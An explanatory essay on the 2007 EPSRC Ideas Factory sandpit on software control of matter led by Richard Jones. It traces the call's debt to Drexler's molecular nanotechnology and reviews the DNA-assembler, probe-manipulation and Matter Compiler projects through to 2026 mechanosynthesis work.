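# Richard Jones and the EPSRC Ideas Factory on the software control of matter

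## What did the call ask for, and how much did it owe to Eric Drexler?

In January 2007 the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), a public body that funds academic physics, chemistry and engineering in Britain, brought a mixed group of scientists to a hotel outside Southampton for a week. It wanted to know whether a machine could arrange atoms or molecules according to a user's blueprint. The event was part of an EPSRC scheme called the Ideas Factory and led to funding for three research projects. Its director was Richard Jones, a polymer physicist at Sheffield University and, according to Physics World's *Blog life*, the council's senior adviser on nanotechnology. He was a surprising choice because the goal closely resembled one the American engineer Eric Drexler had promoted since the 1980s, and Jones was well known for arguing that Drexler's way of reaching it would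 be far harder than its supporters thought.

### Drexler's proposal, and what scientists could already do

Drexler made his case in two books. The first, *Engines of Creation* (1986), was written for general readers and centres on the "assembler", an imagined molecular-scale machine that would bond atoms together in almost any stable pattern. Assemblers would also make more assemblers, so there could be enough of these tiny devices to produce things people can use. His best argument that this was possible came from biology. Jones wrote in Physics World's *The future of nanotechnology* that cells are full of sophisticated nanoscale machines, among them the ribosome, which constructs proteins one amino acid at a time from genetic instructions. Drexler reasoned that if evolution had produced such machines from soft materials and without foresight, engineers ought to do much better.

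*Nanosystems* (1992) gave the technical version. The machinery is rigid, mostly diamond-like, and resembles a shrunken factory with gears, bearings and mills. Its basic operation is mechanosynthesis, in which a tool holds a reactive molecule against a chosen site until a chemical bond forms there. Computers control vast numbers of these operations, which make parts for larger machines to assemble into the finished product. The scheme is called molecular nanotechnology, or MNT. How general Drexler meant it to be is disputed. He had used "universal assembler" as a heading in *Engines*, but he told Open Philanthropy (2015), an American grant-maker, that he never argued assemblers could be universal in the strong sense that a Turing machine, the idealised general-purpose computer, is universal.

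Nobody in 2006 could build anything of the kind, but physicists could move single atoms with a scanning probe microscope, which images a surface by passing a very sharp tip across it. In the scanning tunnelling version, a small electric current crosses the gap between tip and surface. The current changes steeply with distance, so it reveals bumps the size of one atom. The same tip can also push an atom or pick it up. In a famous 1990 demonstration, Don Eigler and Erhard Schweizer used 35 xenon atoms to spell "IBM" on a metal surface, though Open Philanthropy points out that the letters were two-dimensional.

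Chemists had a different method, self-assembly, in which components bind to one another and form an ordered structure without anyone placing them. DNA suits this method well because each strand binds to strands with a matching sequence. A designer can therefore control which pieces bind by choosing their sequences, and with careful design the strands will fold in solution into a planned three-dimensional shape.

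The phrase "matter compiler" appears in Neal Stephenson's novel *The Diamond Age* (1995), where public matter compilers dispense free food and blankets. Berkeley Lab, introducing nanoscience to the public, described Stephenson's machines as able to make almost any object a programmer could imagine. In ordinary computing, a compiler translates a programmer's code into instructions a processor can run. Stephenson was open about his influences, and Drexler appears in the novel in a fresco of nanotechnology's pioneers. The phrase was therefore already associated with Drexler when the council used it.

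### The text of the call

Jones published the text of the call on his blog, Soft Machines, in the post *Software control of matter at the atomic and molecular scale*. The council wanted a "device or scheme" that could "arrange atoms or molecules according to an arbitrary, user-defined blueprint". The requirement that the blueprint be "arbitrary" makes this difficult. Chemists routinely make molecules to order, but they work out a new recipe for each one. A machine that accepts arbitrary blueprints needs a general procedure that works for designs nobody has tried before.

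The next sentence of the call goes further, to a matter compiler whose output is "a macroscopic product in which every atom is precisely placed", meaning a product large enough to see and handle. The call contains no figures, so the following estimate is the author's own. A milligram of carbon, which as diamond would be a chip about two-thirds of a millimetre across, holds about 5 × 10^19 atoms. One tip placing one atom a second would need about 1.6 × 10^12 years to place them all, more than a hundred times the age of the universe. Even a million tips, each placing a million atoms a second, would take about a year and a half. A matter compiler would therefore need either a vast number of machines working at once, which Drexler's self-copying assemblers were meant to provide, or components that place themselves.

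According to the call, even partial progress towards a matter compiler would widen the range of useful materials, in particular "meta-materials", whose fine structure gives them electronic, optical or magnetic properties that a uniform substance lacks. The call was therefore less of a gamble than its first two sentences suggest, because a team could fall far short of a matter compiler and still deliver something the council had said it wanted.

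The call suggests two routes. One takes its cue from rapid prototyping, the technology now better known as 3D printing, and imagines a pick-and-place mechanism working on atoms or molecules, perhaps with a scanning probe. Jones had already sketched what the software would have to do, in Soft Machines' *Quotations for the week*. Chris Peterson had asked him whether chemists couldn't already represent molecular structures in code. They could, he replied, but turning code into matter requires a set of basic physical procedures, something like the machine code of a computer. One such procedure would run roughly as follows:

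1. Strip the protective atoms from point A on a surface.
2. Pick up a building block from a reservoir.
3. Carry it to point A and bond it there.
4. Cap the surface again so that nothing else reacts with it.

A blueprint would then compile into a very long string of such steps. On many materials, though, the outermost atoms of a bare surface shift into a new pattern once they lose their neighbours, an effect called surface reconstruction, and the site the program targets may no longer exist. Philip Moriarty, a Nottingham physicist who works with these microscopes, noted under the Soft Machines post *Molecular nanotechnology, Drexler and Nanosystems* that hydrogen-capped diamond is one of the few surfaces that stay regular enough for site-by-site work. He thought Drexler had chosen it well. But a routine that works on diamond may be useless on another material, which would make it harder to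 build from arbitrary blueprints.

The other route is DNA nanotechnology, in which the program is, in the call's phrase, "implicit within the structure of the building blocks themselves". The user writes the blueprint into the sequences, mixes the strands and waits. Speed is much less of a problem because all the strands in a test tube can pair up at the same time, but generality is still a problem. In Soft Machines' *It’s all about metamaterials*, written in the run-up to the event, Jones conceded that DNA already gave software control of matter "in some very limited sense", but said nobody knew whether the method would generalise. If anybody had known, he wrote, there would have been no point in holding the Ideas Factory.

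Self-assembly also raises a question that chemistry alone cannot answer, which is how to choose components that will form the desired shape and no other. The council presumably had this in mind when it wrote that the problem reached into fundamental questions in computer science. It invited developmental biologists and specialists in evolutionary computing as well as surface physicists and chemists.

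### How much of it came from Drexler

Jones said Moriarty had proposed the topic, and Moriarty's history with Drexler's ideas is the best available evidence of where it came from.

In December 2004 Moriarty wrote an eight-page letter to Chris Phoenix of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, an American group that expected MNT to arrive soon and wanted governments to prepare for it. Jones put the letter online with his Soft Machines post *Is mechanosynthesis feasible?*. It mainly criticised a plan by Robert Freitas, one of Drexler's allies, for the first steps of building with diamond. Freitas needed a tool molecule with a handle big enough for a microscope to hold, and proposed to grow the handle outwards from the molecule as an upside-down diamond pyramid. Moriarty, who knew how crystals grow on surfaces, doubted that the diamond would grow into that shape, and Jones agreed with him.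 Phoenix pointed out that Freitas had a second method, pressing a broken microscope tip onto the molecule and letting the two bond. Moriarty replied by quoting Freitas's own description of the resulting tool, in which the position and orientation of the molecule were "poorly controlled", a serious defect for chemistry that is supposed to be accurate to the atom.

The two men also argued about what would show that something can work. Moriarty complained that when he questioned a particular reaction in *Nanosystems*, Drexler answered that another would do. Jones thought Drexler's supporters overlooked that every system they tried and discarded took them further from a machine that could make anything chemistry permits. By January 2005 the correspondence ran to 56 pages. In the comments on Soft Machines' second *Is mechanosynthesis feasible?* post, Moriarty wrote that it had "firmed up" his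 position as a strong critic of Drexler's vision. He and Freitas still agreed to go on discussing the science of mechanosynthesis, but privately and as collaborators.

Jones was among the speakers at a public debate at Nottingham in August 2005. In *Nanotechnology*, his introduction to the transcript, Moriarty (2005) placed "matter compilation" at the core of Drexler's proposals and explained that it meant using a hierarchy of molecular machines to make macroscopic products of virtually any design. He thought the "virtually anything" part was fundamentally flawed, but he called computer-controlled chemistry with single atoms and molecules an "inspiring yet demonstrably valid concept". He thought *Nanosystems* lacked the detailed chemistry of the lowest-level steps. He wrote that an experimental programme to develop those steps would be "a laudable and exciting goal", but that no such programme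 existed.

About a year later EPSRC issued a call that could fund one, on a topic he had proposed. That seems unlikely to be a coincidence, especially since the council's terms "matter compiler" and "macroscopic product" are so close to the words Moriarty had used to summarise Drexler.

Drexler's supporters recognised the idea. In *UK pulling ahead on nanotechnology matter compiler*, the Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, called the matter compiler an American idea and said it was "green with envy". It also guessed that the Nottingham debate had encouraged Moriarty to pursue the topic. Foresight had an obvious interest in claiming the credit, so this is weak evidence by itself. A remark by the chemist Lee Cronin, who was part of one of the funded projects, is slightly better evidence. In Nanowerk's *Building tomorrow's nanofactory* (2007), reprinted from *Chemistry World*, he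 said that if the project worked it would "redefine nanotechnology as it should have been", which the reporter took as a reference to Drexler's concepts.

Moriarty himself put the other side most strongly. When a reader of Soft Machines suggested that Drexler had inspired the whole field of nanoscience, Moriarty answered "Absolutely, completely not". He pointed out that the first paper on the scanning tunnelling microscope came out several years before he began his doctorate in 1990, and that neither it nor the "IBM" paper cites Drexler. He said the thirty or so students who had passed through the Nottingham group came because of images of single atoms and results like Eigler's. He granted that the Nobel laureate Richard Smalley had credited *Engines of Creation* with drawing him into nanotechnology, but Smalley read it in 1991, six years after he and his colleagues reported the carbon molecule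 that made them famous.

All of this is persuasive about the field but has little bearing on this one call. Moriarty had spent months arguing about *Nanosystems* in detail before he proposed the call's topic. In the same thread, he remarked that he and Jones, who went on to direct the Ideas Factory, belonged to a rather small minority of physicists who had taken the trouble to read the book.

A better reason for caution comes from the social scientist Kearnes (2008), who observed in *Informationalising Matter* that "control over the structure of matter" had become the default objective of nanoscale research in general. A council could ask for finer control over atoms without having Drexler in mind, and the sentence about partial progress can be explained without him. The arbitrary blueprint and the macroscopic product are harder to explain without him. In his comments on Soft Machines, Moriarty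 had written that he did not know of a single group trying to carry out even the basic steps of mechanosynthesis, let alone build large objects that way.

So the call owes Drexler mainly its goal. It leaves the means open. It does not specify diamond or any other material, and it does not mention gears, nanofactories or machines that copy themselves. The benefits it names are electronic, optical and magnetic, which are not what *Nanosystems* is about.

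If Jones is right about where Drexler was original, the DNA route is closer to Drexler's own contribution than the probe route is, although the probe looks more Drexlerian and the DNA route seems more orthodox. In a comment on the website of The New Atlantis, Jones traced the idea of doing chemistry by physical manipulation to Richard Feynman's 1959 lecture on miniaturisation, and found Drexler's real originality in his use of biology, with the ribosome as a model.

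Jones does not appear to have said anywhere that Drexler inspired the call. The link is an inference from the call's wording and from what Moriarty had written beforehand. Jones came nearest to the subject in Soft Machines, shortly before the event, when he asked whether software control of matter would lead to "the full MNT vision of Drexler" and answered, "I don't think so." In a later interview, which Foresight Institute's *What kind of nanomachines will advanced nanotechnology use?* reproduces in part, he said that *Engines of Creation* had inspired him, "like many people", but he was not talking about the Ideas Factory.

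## How did the week work, and what did Jones do as director?

The call did not specify methods, and EPSRC sought them through a "sandpit", a five-day residential workshop in which researchers from different fields invent projects together and compete for money the council has already set aside. EPSRC had been running sandpits since 2004. Its 2008 brochure, *Welcome to the IDEAS Factory*, lists subjects including gun crime, urban noise and the pipes and cables under city streets. These were practical problems, and police forces or city planners were waiting for answers to some of them. No comparable group was waiting for a matter compiler, but EPSRC also used sandpits to start new lines of research in emerging fields.

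### From open call to proposal

EPSRC awards its ordinary grants through what it calls responsive mode. A researcher writes a proposal, specialists comment on it in writing, and a panel ranks it against others. "The perception is that responsive mode funding can be risk-averse," Philippa Hemmings of EPSRC told *Chemistry World*, in the article that Nanowerk reprinted. She offered no figures, but the review process could explain the perception. Referees can nearly always find a reason an unprecedented idea might fail, and a proposal that needs both surface physics and computer science may have no referee who can judge all of it.

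In a sandpit, the council commits money to a problem before anybody has a proposal, and teams get criticism while they are still working out their ideas and can act on it. In *IDEAS Factory*, EPSRC calls this "real-time peer review" and says it wants "more risk-accepting" research than normal circumstances produce.

Anyone eligible for EPSRC funding could apply for the January event, which in practice meant scientists at British universities and research institutes. The deadline was noon on 2 November 2006, according to the Foresight Institute, and there were 20 to 30 places. EPSRC's current general criteria, set out in *Sandpits*, are the ability to work in a team, explain research to non-experts, contribute where disciplines meet and develop highly original ideas. Applicants do not need to know the problem area already. In the University of Glasgow's *The Sandpit Experience*, a researcher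 who attended a later sandpit recalled a simple form, mostly about such skills, and instructions suggesting that psychologists would help with the selection.

The group chosen for January 2007 was more specialised than those criteria suggest. Shortly before the week began, Jones wrote in the Soft Machines post *Software control of matter* that the group's fields included supramolecular chemistry (the study of structures that molecules form without ordinary chemical bonds between them), scanning probe microscopy, surface science and computer science. Some members were among Britain's most eminent nanoscientists, and others were young research fellows and postdocs.

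They met from Monday 8 to Friday 12 January. EPSRC gives the usual order of events in a sandpit roughly as follows:

1. The participants discuss the problem until they agree on what it is and on a vocabulary that all of them understand.
2. Small groups form around the first ideas. The members choose one another according to the skills an idea needs.
3. Each group pitches its idea, hears the objections, reworks it and pitches again. It also works out what resources the project would need.
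4. The groups present their proposals and rank them in order of priority. The director and mentors then recommend to EPSRC which to fund.

Nobody can drop in for a day, because the evaluation goes on all week. A reader of Soft Machines asked whether the event's blog was a suitable place for half-baked ideas. The reply, evidently from Jones, was that nearly all the ideas should be half-baked at the start of the week, but that by the end the group should have settled on a few that could be made rigorous.

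EPSRC has been inconsistent about who decides which projects are funded. Its 2008 brochure gave the "final funding decision" to the group itself, whereas under the current guidance the director and mentors make a recommendation to the council. The current guidance seems to fit January 2007 better, because after the week Jones described the three chosen projects only as "likely to go forward for funding" in Soft Machines' *New projects for the Software Control of Matter*.

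Under both versions, some of the people judging the proposals stand to gain from them. Peter Styring, who led a team at a sandpit on green chemistry, recalled in the EPSRC brochure that participants formed close alliances but that "when funding was mentioned it got more cut-throat". As a safeguard, the council bars the director and mentors from receiving any of the money, which leaves them free to act as referees.

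It is hard to tell from EPSRC's own material how well the method works. The brochure quotes an independent review panel on the "universally positive impact for those attending", but a week can benefit the people who attend without producing research that responsive mode would have turned down. Somebody involved in the January event raised this risk beforehand, in an unsigned comment under Jones's Soft Machines post announcing the call. The commenter described the worst case as a few "entirely fundable" projects in surface chemistry and self-assembly, which could be criticised as too much like the proposals that pass normal peer review.

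### Jones's part

Jones took the job knowing that it made him ineligible for the funding. "One person who won't be getting any funding from this is me," he wrote on Soft Machines. This was a sacrifice, because his research would have made him a plausible applicant. Physics World described it as being about polymers at surfaces and interfaces.

According to EPSRC, a director normally starts work about six months before a sandpit. The director appoints the mentors, makes sure the call reaches people with the right skills, and chooses the participants with the mentors. During the week, the director keeps the group focused on its main aim and stops the pressure from becoming destructive, while professional facilitators handle the timetable. Afterwards, the director advises on the funded projects and helps monitor them.

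As director, Jones, a critic of Drexler, had a say in who came and in what the council heard at the end. He could have used this influence to keep Drexler's approach out. But the participants devised the projects, and one of the three that went forward was about building devices by positioning molecules. Jones did not block it, although he and Moriarty had criticised this part of Drexler's programme more closely than any other.

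One of the mentors, Jack Stilgoe, came from outside science. He worked at Demos, a London think tank. Jones explained on Soft Machines that Stilgoe had long observed nanotechnology but was not a nanoscientist, so he would have no preconceptions about what might work. Stilgoe had surely formed some after watching the field for so long, but he had no research of his own to promote.

### The public blog

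Stilgoe's particular task was to relay comments from a public blog that Jones had set up for the event. The original hope was that EPSRC, which has its offices in Swindon, would host and run it. Paul Rouse, who was in charge of the Ideas Factory at the council, was very keen, but "hosting a blog is too much for the massive computers in Swindon", as Jones put it on Soft Machines. Jones ended up running the blog alone.

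Jones asked readers how to achieve software control of matter, what materials it might make, and what social or economic good those materials would do. Stilgoe would collate the answers and report them to the participants, whose reactions would then appear on the blog. Jones also promised to have EPSRC email all the participants about it before they arrived.

A commenter who signed himself Philip, presumably Moriarty, thought this would be an interesting experiment in "upstream" public engagement. The term was common in British science policy at the time, and Jones explained its background in Soft Machines' *Public Engagement and Nanotechnology*. After the rows over genetically modified crops and mad cow disease, social scientists argued that the authorities had wrongly treated public distrust as ignorance that more facts would cure. They wanted a conversation with the public instead, early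 enough for people's views to change the direction of the research. Demos had popularised the idea in a pamphlet and was testing it in experiments that it later reported in *Nanodialogues*. Jones's blog was about as far upstream as possible, because the research proposals did not exist yet.

In *On the “Software control of matter” blog*, on Soft Machines, Jones named the contributors so far as Jim Moore, Phillip Huggan, someone calling himself "Nanoenthusiast", Robert Freitas and Chris Phoenix. They were not a cross-section of the public. Freitas and Phoenix both advocated Drexler's programme and already knew Moriarty from the dispute over mechanosynthesis. Jones had sought such readers. In *Now we all can assist UK nanotechnology project*, on the Foresight Institute's website, Christine published a message from him that asked for contributions from around the world and mentioned the social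 and ethical implications as well as the science. American supporters of Drexler could not apply to the sandpit, so they could take part only through the blog.

Jones's blog was useful for consulting experts and enthusiasts, but it was a weak form of public engagement. EPSRC consulted the public much more thoroughly in 2008, when it had to decide which medical uses of nanotechnology to fund. It commissioned workshops in four cities, each with 22 lay people chosen for demographic balance, and then picked the two areas the participants had liked best. In Soft Machines, Jones used these workshops as his example when he surveyed British experience of public engagement, and he left out his own blog. He wrote there that the big question about any such exercise is "what difference has it made". When he announced the three projects, he did not credit any part of them to a reader's comment.

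A 2007 *Nature* editorial on public engagement with nanotechnology was more generous, calling the blog a "taste of true upstream thinking by nanoscientists", as Jones reported in Soft Machines' *Enough talk already*. A commenter called Jack, almost certainly Stilgoe, welcomed the editorial as a reminder to policy-makers that scientists were willing to take part. Another commenter wondered whether Jack's sample was biased, since any scientist who talked to Demos was by definition open to the idea. Jack conceded the point, but said that groups of scientists with no previous interest had mostly found the discussions rewarding too.

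### The money and the reaction

EPSRC set aside £1.5 million for the event. In January 2007 Jones wrote on Soft Machines that this sum would "initially" fund all three projects, and that the ideas deserved a lot more. In October *Chemistry World*, in the article on Nanowerk, gave the total as £2.5 million, with funding to last until 2010. Jones's "initially" is consistent with a later increase, but neither he nor the magazine explained where the extra million came from. Even £2.5 million over about three years was only roughly a thousandth of the council's spending, which the EPSRC brochure put at around £740 million a year.

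Drexler's supporters were delighted anyway. When the first project description appeared, Christine asked in *Brits take lead toward advanced nanotechnology* why American government funders could not be "this visionary". After the other two followed, she joked in *U.K. nanotechnology project causing U.S. nanoenvy* that the entire American community interested in atomically precise manufacturing had applied to emigrate. She still called the projects only "very likely to be funded". In October she announced the grants in *UK takes lead in the nanotechnology that matters*, a headline she admitted was perhaps "a bit overstated", and predicted that similar projects would follow elsewhere.

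The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, where Phoenix was director of research, went much further. Within a fortnight of the sandpit, it issued a statement about "breakthrough results" in Britain. ScienceBlog's *British Breakthrough Highlights Nanotech Policy Gap* carries the statement in full. The Center thought molecular manufacturing could now arrive far sooner than people had imagined, and expected the three projects to achieve in a few years what might otherwise have taken twenty. It argued that if nanofactories could build more nanofactories, the consequences might range from better health care to a new arms race, and that existing policy did not cover them. "Now it appears that our time to prepare is getting shorter," said Mike Treder, its executive director. KurzweilAI's *British Breakthrough Highlights Nanotechnology Policy Gap* (2007) repeated the news and the phrase "breakthrough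 results".

The week had produced three plans for research that nobody had started, not results, and the Center itself called them proposals further down its statement. The Center also said EPSRC had already assured the funding, when Jones was still calling it "likely". Bott (2007), in *Creator scientists*, a piece for the journal *Soft Matter*, more accurately wrote that the scientists had set out "to develop a programme of research" for building matter to a design.

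The Center's timing was no better supported. It wrote that the scientists hoped to finish in three to five years, and a reader of Soft Machines asked why the projects would need that long. Someone who referred to the projects as "we" replied, without signing, that the detailed proposals would contain timetables but that these were "essentially imaginative". Work this ambitious takes time, either to get something working or to decide that it never will. The Center gave no basis for the twenty years the projects were supposed to save.

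A milder version of its case is reasonable. Phoenix said the event showed that molecular manufacturing was now a fruitful topic for scientists, and a national funding agency had funded something close to it. The argument for preparing policy early also doesn't depend on a breakthrough, since anyone who takes nanofactories seriously could have made it before the sandpit met. But Treder claimed that the date had moved, and a week of planning is very weak evidence for that. Nine months later *Chemistry World* reported that the researchers were only just starting work on a machine that "doesn't - and may never - exist".

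## What did the three projects try to build, and what did they achieve?

Two of the projects were experimental. Software-controlled assembly of oligomers used DNA, while Directed Reconfigurable Nanomachines used scanning probes and, to a lesser extent, self-assembly. The third, the Matter Compiler, was a software project to work out how people might program a molecular assembler, which nobody had built. Only the DNA project has clearly led to a working machine roughly like the one planned, and it is uncertain how much the sandpit contributed to that result.

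### Software-controlled assembly of oligomers

Andrew Turberfield, a physicist at Oxford, led the attempt to make oligomers to order. Oligomers are short chains of molecular building blocks joined by covalent bonds. He worked with the chemists Rachel O'Reilly and Eugen Stulz, and they took the ribosome as their model.

The University of Southampton's *Software-controlled assembly of oligomers* describes the plan. A user would choose a sequence of building blocks, which could be anything from small molecules to nanoparticles. Software would convert the sequence into DNA bases, and a commercial supplier would make that DNA as an "instruction tape". The machine, a set of molecules, would read the tape and bond the blocks in the specified order. The team aimed to make a catalyst and a molecular wire that could carry energy and charge.

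Turberfield told *Chemistry World*, in the article on Nanowerk, that the device would be a proof of concept. It might make molecules quickly for a research laboratory, but he did not intend it for mass production. So even if the device had worked completely, it would have fallen well short of the macroscopic product sought in the call. Nadrian Seeman, a New York chemist working on similar ideas, warned that "getting chemistry more complicated than DNA chemistry to work is hard".

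Unlike DNA strands, most building blocks do not pair up with their partners unaided, so the team relied on DNA-templated synthesis, a technique from David Liu's group at Harvard. Each building block is attached to the end of a short DNA strand called an adapter. When two adapters pair up, their blocks end up side by side and react much faster than they would loose in solution. To make a chain, the machine has to bring the adapters together one after another, in the right order, while all the others float in the same tube.

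In *Multistep DNA-templated reactions for the synthesis of functional sequence controlled oligomers*, McKee, Milnes and colleagues (2010) described a way of doing this in which DNA strands displace one another between reactions. They designed it for chains of any length, with every bond forming in nearly the same surroundings and only one purification, at the end. However, each new reaction needed an outside signal to start it. Liu's group published a DNA system the same year that ran by itself, using a molecular motor that joined three building blocks in the order set by its track.

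The team removed that need in a machine it published in *Nature Chemistry* in 2016. Meng, Muscat and colleagues, in *An autonomous molecular assembler for programmable chemical synthesis*, built it from DNA hairpins, which are strands that fold back on themselves and hide part of their sequence in a loop. Suppose a user wants a starter block, then a block based on the amino acid alanine, then a fluorescent dye. The synthesis goes like this:

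1. The starter block sits on a strand called the cargo, which is paired with an initiator strand, I. The tube also contains hairpin A, which carries the alanine block, and hairpin B, which carries the dye.
2. The user adds two instruction hairpins, "I>A" and "A>B". The first binds to the end of the initiator, opens and takes over the cargo. Its loop had hidden a sequence that matches hairpin A, and this sequence is now free to bind.
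3. Hairpin A binds, opens and takes over the cargo in turn. The alanine block now lies beside the starter and reacts with it, coming off its own adapter and staying on the cargo.
4. The opening of hairpin A exposes a sequence that matches A>B, which brings in the dye in the same way.

The program is therefore a set of separate strands rather than the single tape of the original plan, and changing the set of strands changes the product. The researchers detected no coupling when they used no instructions. With "I>B" alone, the dye bonded directly to the starter.

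They made two kinds of bond with this machinery, carbon–carbon double bonds and the peptide bonds found in proteins. The longest programmed chain with double bonds had four blocks. To make a longer peptide, they used a repeating instruction, "C>C", and supplied about fifteen blocks for every chain. After 18 hours on ice, the longest chains had seven units and made up only 5.5% of the total. The most common length was four units, at 32%. These percentages are estimates from peak heights in a mass spectrum of the mixture, not from weighing purified product.

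Chains came out short or incomplete partly because the next DNA hairpin can arrive before the current peptide reaction has finished. At one of the concentrations used, a new hairpin arrives about every 20 minutes, while half of the peptide reactions finish within five minutes. Even if every step lasted exactly 20 minutes, about one chain in sixteen would miss its block at each step. Real steps vary in length and are shorter in more concentrated mixtures. The growing end of the chain also gets further from each successive block, which makes later reactions less likely.

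Meng and colleagues could also read back the order in which the instruction hairpins had joined. The opened hairpins lie end to end beside the product in that order. The researchers linked them into one strand, copied it by PCR (the standard way of amplifying DNA), put the copies into bacteria and sequenced the DNA from the resulting colonies. The order matched the program. The DNA records only which hairpins joined, and a hairpin can join without its block reacting. In the example above, a chain that had skipped the alanine would carry the same record as a complete one. Chemistry World's *DNA machine can be programmed to produce a wide range of polymers* therefore went too far in concluding that the team could know the precise structure of each product.

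Liu called the machine "one of the most impressive examples of autonomous, programmable organic synthesis to date". His opinion carries some weight because his group had built a competing system. Still, the 2016 products were demonstrations and did not include the wire or the catalyst.

The sandpit can reasonably be credited with the 2010 paper, which the University of Southampton lists as an output of its share of the grant. The sandpit's link to the 2016 machine is less certain. Meng and colleagues thank EPSRC for seven grants, but Southampton's sandpit grant, EP/F009186/1, is not among them. Two of the seven, EP/F008597/1 and EP/F009062/1, have similar numbers and may be other partners' shares of the same project, but this is a guess. The team also had a separate EPSRC grant, described in the University of Southampton's *Molecular Software and Hardware for Programmed Chemical Synthesis*.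 Several papers listed there are also on the sandpit grant's list, but the 2010 paper is only on the sandpit grant's list.

### Directed Reconfigurable Nanomachines

Rasmita Raval of the University of Liverpool led the second experimental project. Her collaborators included Philip Moriarty at Nottingham, Lee Cronin at Glasgow, and partners in Sheffield and Brighton. The team wanted to build in three dimensions rather than move atoms across a surface. A computer would steer each part along a planned path to within a nanometre or less.

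*Directed Reconfigurable Nanomachines*, the proposal on the website of UKRI (which now includes EPSRC), describes a test system with three parts. An energy harvester would take in energy, a switchable link would control whether that energy went any further, and an output would turn it into light or movement. In the long term, the team hoped to arrange and trigger such units to make "an autonomous, abiotic nanomachine", meaning one that runs by itself and has no biological parts.

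Moriarty explained to *Chemistry World* how the probe and the chemistry might work together. Electrons from the microscope tip would change the shape of molecules attached to a nanoparticle. That change would spread like falling dominoes and force reactions on either side of the particle. The physicists would refine the tips and the transfer of energy, and the chemists would organise the self-assembly that a series of probes could set off. If this had worked, one touch of the tip could have caused several reactions, which would have eased the probe route's speed problem.

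The results Nottingham reported at the end were much more modest. Working mainly with Sheffield, its researchers had developed a way to find the same nanoparticle again on a large surface and measure the light it gives off. *Combining nanoscale manipulation with macroscale relocation of single quantum dots* (Quacquarelli, Woolley and colleagues, 2012) describes the method. Quantum dots are semiconductor crystals a few nanometres across, and their colour depends on their size. The researchers scattered them over a very flat piece of sapphire marked with a grid of gold pillars five micrometres apart. The pillars gave each small square a coordinate that people could look up under any microscope.

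The researchers picked one dot and swept its neighbours away with the tip of an atomic force microscope, a kind of scanning probe microscope. A bitmap image controlled where the tip pressed hard and where it pressed lightly, so the chosen dot stayed in place. They could also push a dot into position. They then moved samples between two laboratories about 50 kilometres apart and found the same dot in both. Under a laser, the dot emitted light at 608 nanometres, close to the supplier's figure of 610, while a cleared patch a micrometre away emitted no such light. Their optics could not show the blinking that usually identifies a single dot, so they relied on the microscope images and the narrow range of wavelengths in the emitted light.

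The Nottingham account on the UKRI page gives the surface as 2 × 2 cm and compares the task to finding a football in an area the size of Ireland, but the paper gives the surface as 10 × 10 mm. The comparison fits the smaller figure better. If a five-nanometre dot were the size of a football, a 10 mm square would be about 440 kilometres on each side, which is already larger than Ireland.

The technique is useful but far from producing a nanomachine, because the researchers pushed ready-made particles around on a flat surface and did not bond them together. Each manipulation took a skilled operator several hours, which they admitted was "hardly a cost-effective, scalable process". They therefore wrote software that finds the grid, picks out single dots by height and shape, and checks the result after each move. This was a real step towards software control, although they gave no figures for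 how much faster it was. They also suggested using dots of two colours to build structures that pass energy from one dot to another, which is as close as the paper comes to the harvester and the link.

The UKRI page lists this one paper and *Giants of the Infinitesimal*, a public engagement project that grew out of the work. The page covers only Nottingham's share of the grant, so it shows little of what Liverpool, Glasgow and Brighton achieved.

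### The Matter Compiler

Harris Makatsoris at Brunel University led a group of computer scientists and chemists who wanted to write the software for an assembler before the assembler existed. The proposal, which Christine copied onto the Foresight Institute's website, calls for a high-level language for describing what to build and a compiler to translate that description into instructions for the machine. It describes the work as partly "an exercise in foresight" and partly a prototype. *Chemistry World* reported that the assembler was meant to work without human intervention.

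As Jones had pointed out, the compiler needed a list of basic physical operations, but Makatsoris's group had none. They would have had to guess which atoms or molecules a tip could pick up, where it could bond them and how often it would fail. They would also have needed a way to find a workable order for the operations, because a piece placed too early can block the tip's path to the next site.

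The DNA route hardly has this problem. To make a chain of A, B and C on the 2016 machine, a user needs the hairpins I>A, A>B and B>C, which they could work out without a computer. The Matter Compiler was therefore mostly for the probe route, where the hardware was least ready.

It is unclear what the project produced. Its publications, if any, are hard to trace, and neither the quantum-dot paper nor the 2016 DNA paper cites a language or compiler from it.

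### Where the two routes stand now

The probe route has advanced a great deal in 2026 through work at CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa, Canada. Robert Freitas, whose plan for a diamond-handled tool Moriarty had criticised in 2004, is a co-author of the new results. The company avoids the handle by reversing the microscope's usual arrangement. Each tool molecule stands on three short legs on a silicon surface, and a flat silicon chip above it replaces the sharp tip. Each upright molecule acts as a probe that images the chip, and it can also bond part of itself to the chip. Some molecules land badly, but they give poor images, so the operators can avoid them.

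Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026), in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, used this arrangement to place pairs of carbon atoms on hydrogen-capped silicon at 4 kelvin, just above absolute zero. They first knocked two hydrogen atoms off the silicon with voltage pulses to create a reactive site. Then they removed the iodine atom that protects the tool's carbon, lined the tool up with the site and switched the voltage off. They brought the surfaces closer on each attempt until a bond formed. When they pulled the surfaces apart, the carbon usually broke off the tool and stayed on the silicon. This is close to the routine Jones had sketched before the Ideas Factory, except that each building block comes loaded on its own tool.

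The largest pattern was an X of nine units, or 18 carbon atoms. The researchers also added carbon to units already in place, making chains of four atoms. To test how reliable the method was, they measured each step in building two such chains side by side:

| Step | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Place the first two-carbon unit | 184 of 197 | 93% |
| Place a second unit next to it | 71 of 73 | 97% |
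| Lengthen one unit to four carbons | 45 of 49 | 92% |
| Lengthen the other unit to four carbons | 27 of 32 | 84% |

If failures are independent, the whole sequence should work about 70% of the time. That is impressive for four steps, but even if each step worked 97% of the time, only about one attempt in twenty would get through a hundred steps without a mistake.

Preparing the surface made a large difference. Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, used the same tool on bare silicon and deposited carbon in only 107 of 197 attempts, about 54%. Often the tool pulled a silicon atom out of the chip instead. This unpredictability limited them to about five operations in a row when making a particular arrangement. They then redesigned the tool to remove silicon deliberately, replacing the germanium atom that held the carbon with a carbon atom, which makes a stronger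 bond, and shortening the legs. The new tool removed silicon in all 63 attempts at 4 kelvin and all 100 at 77 kelvin, and they used it to carve an L shape by taking out about ten atoms.

The researchers identified these structures by comparing microscope images with simulations. The match is good, although the simulated image of the four-carbon chain has a feature missing from the real one, which Cowie and colleagues attribute to limited resolution. Blue and colleagues state that the company hopes to commercialise the technique and that the underlying data are not public. It would therefore be useful for another laboratory to repeat the work.

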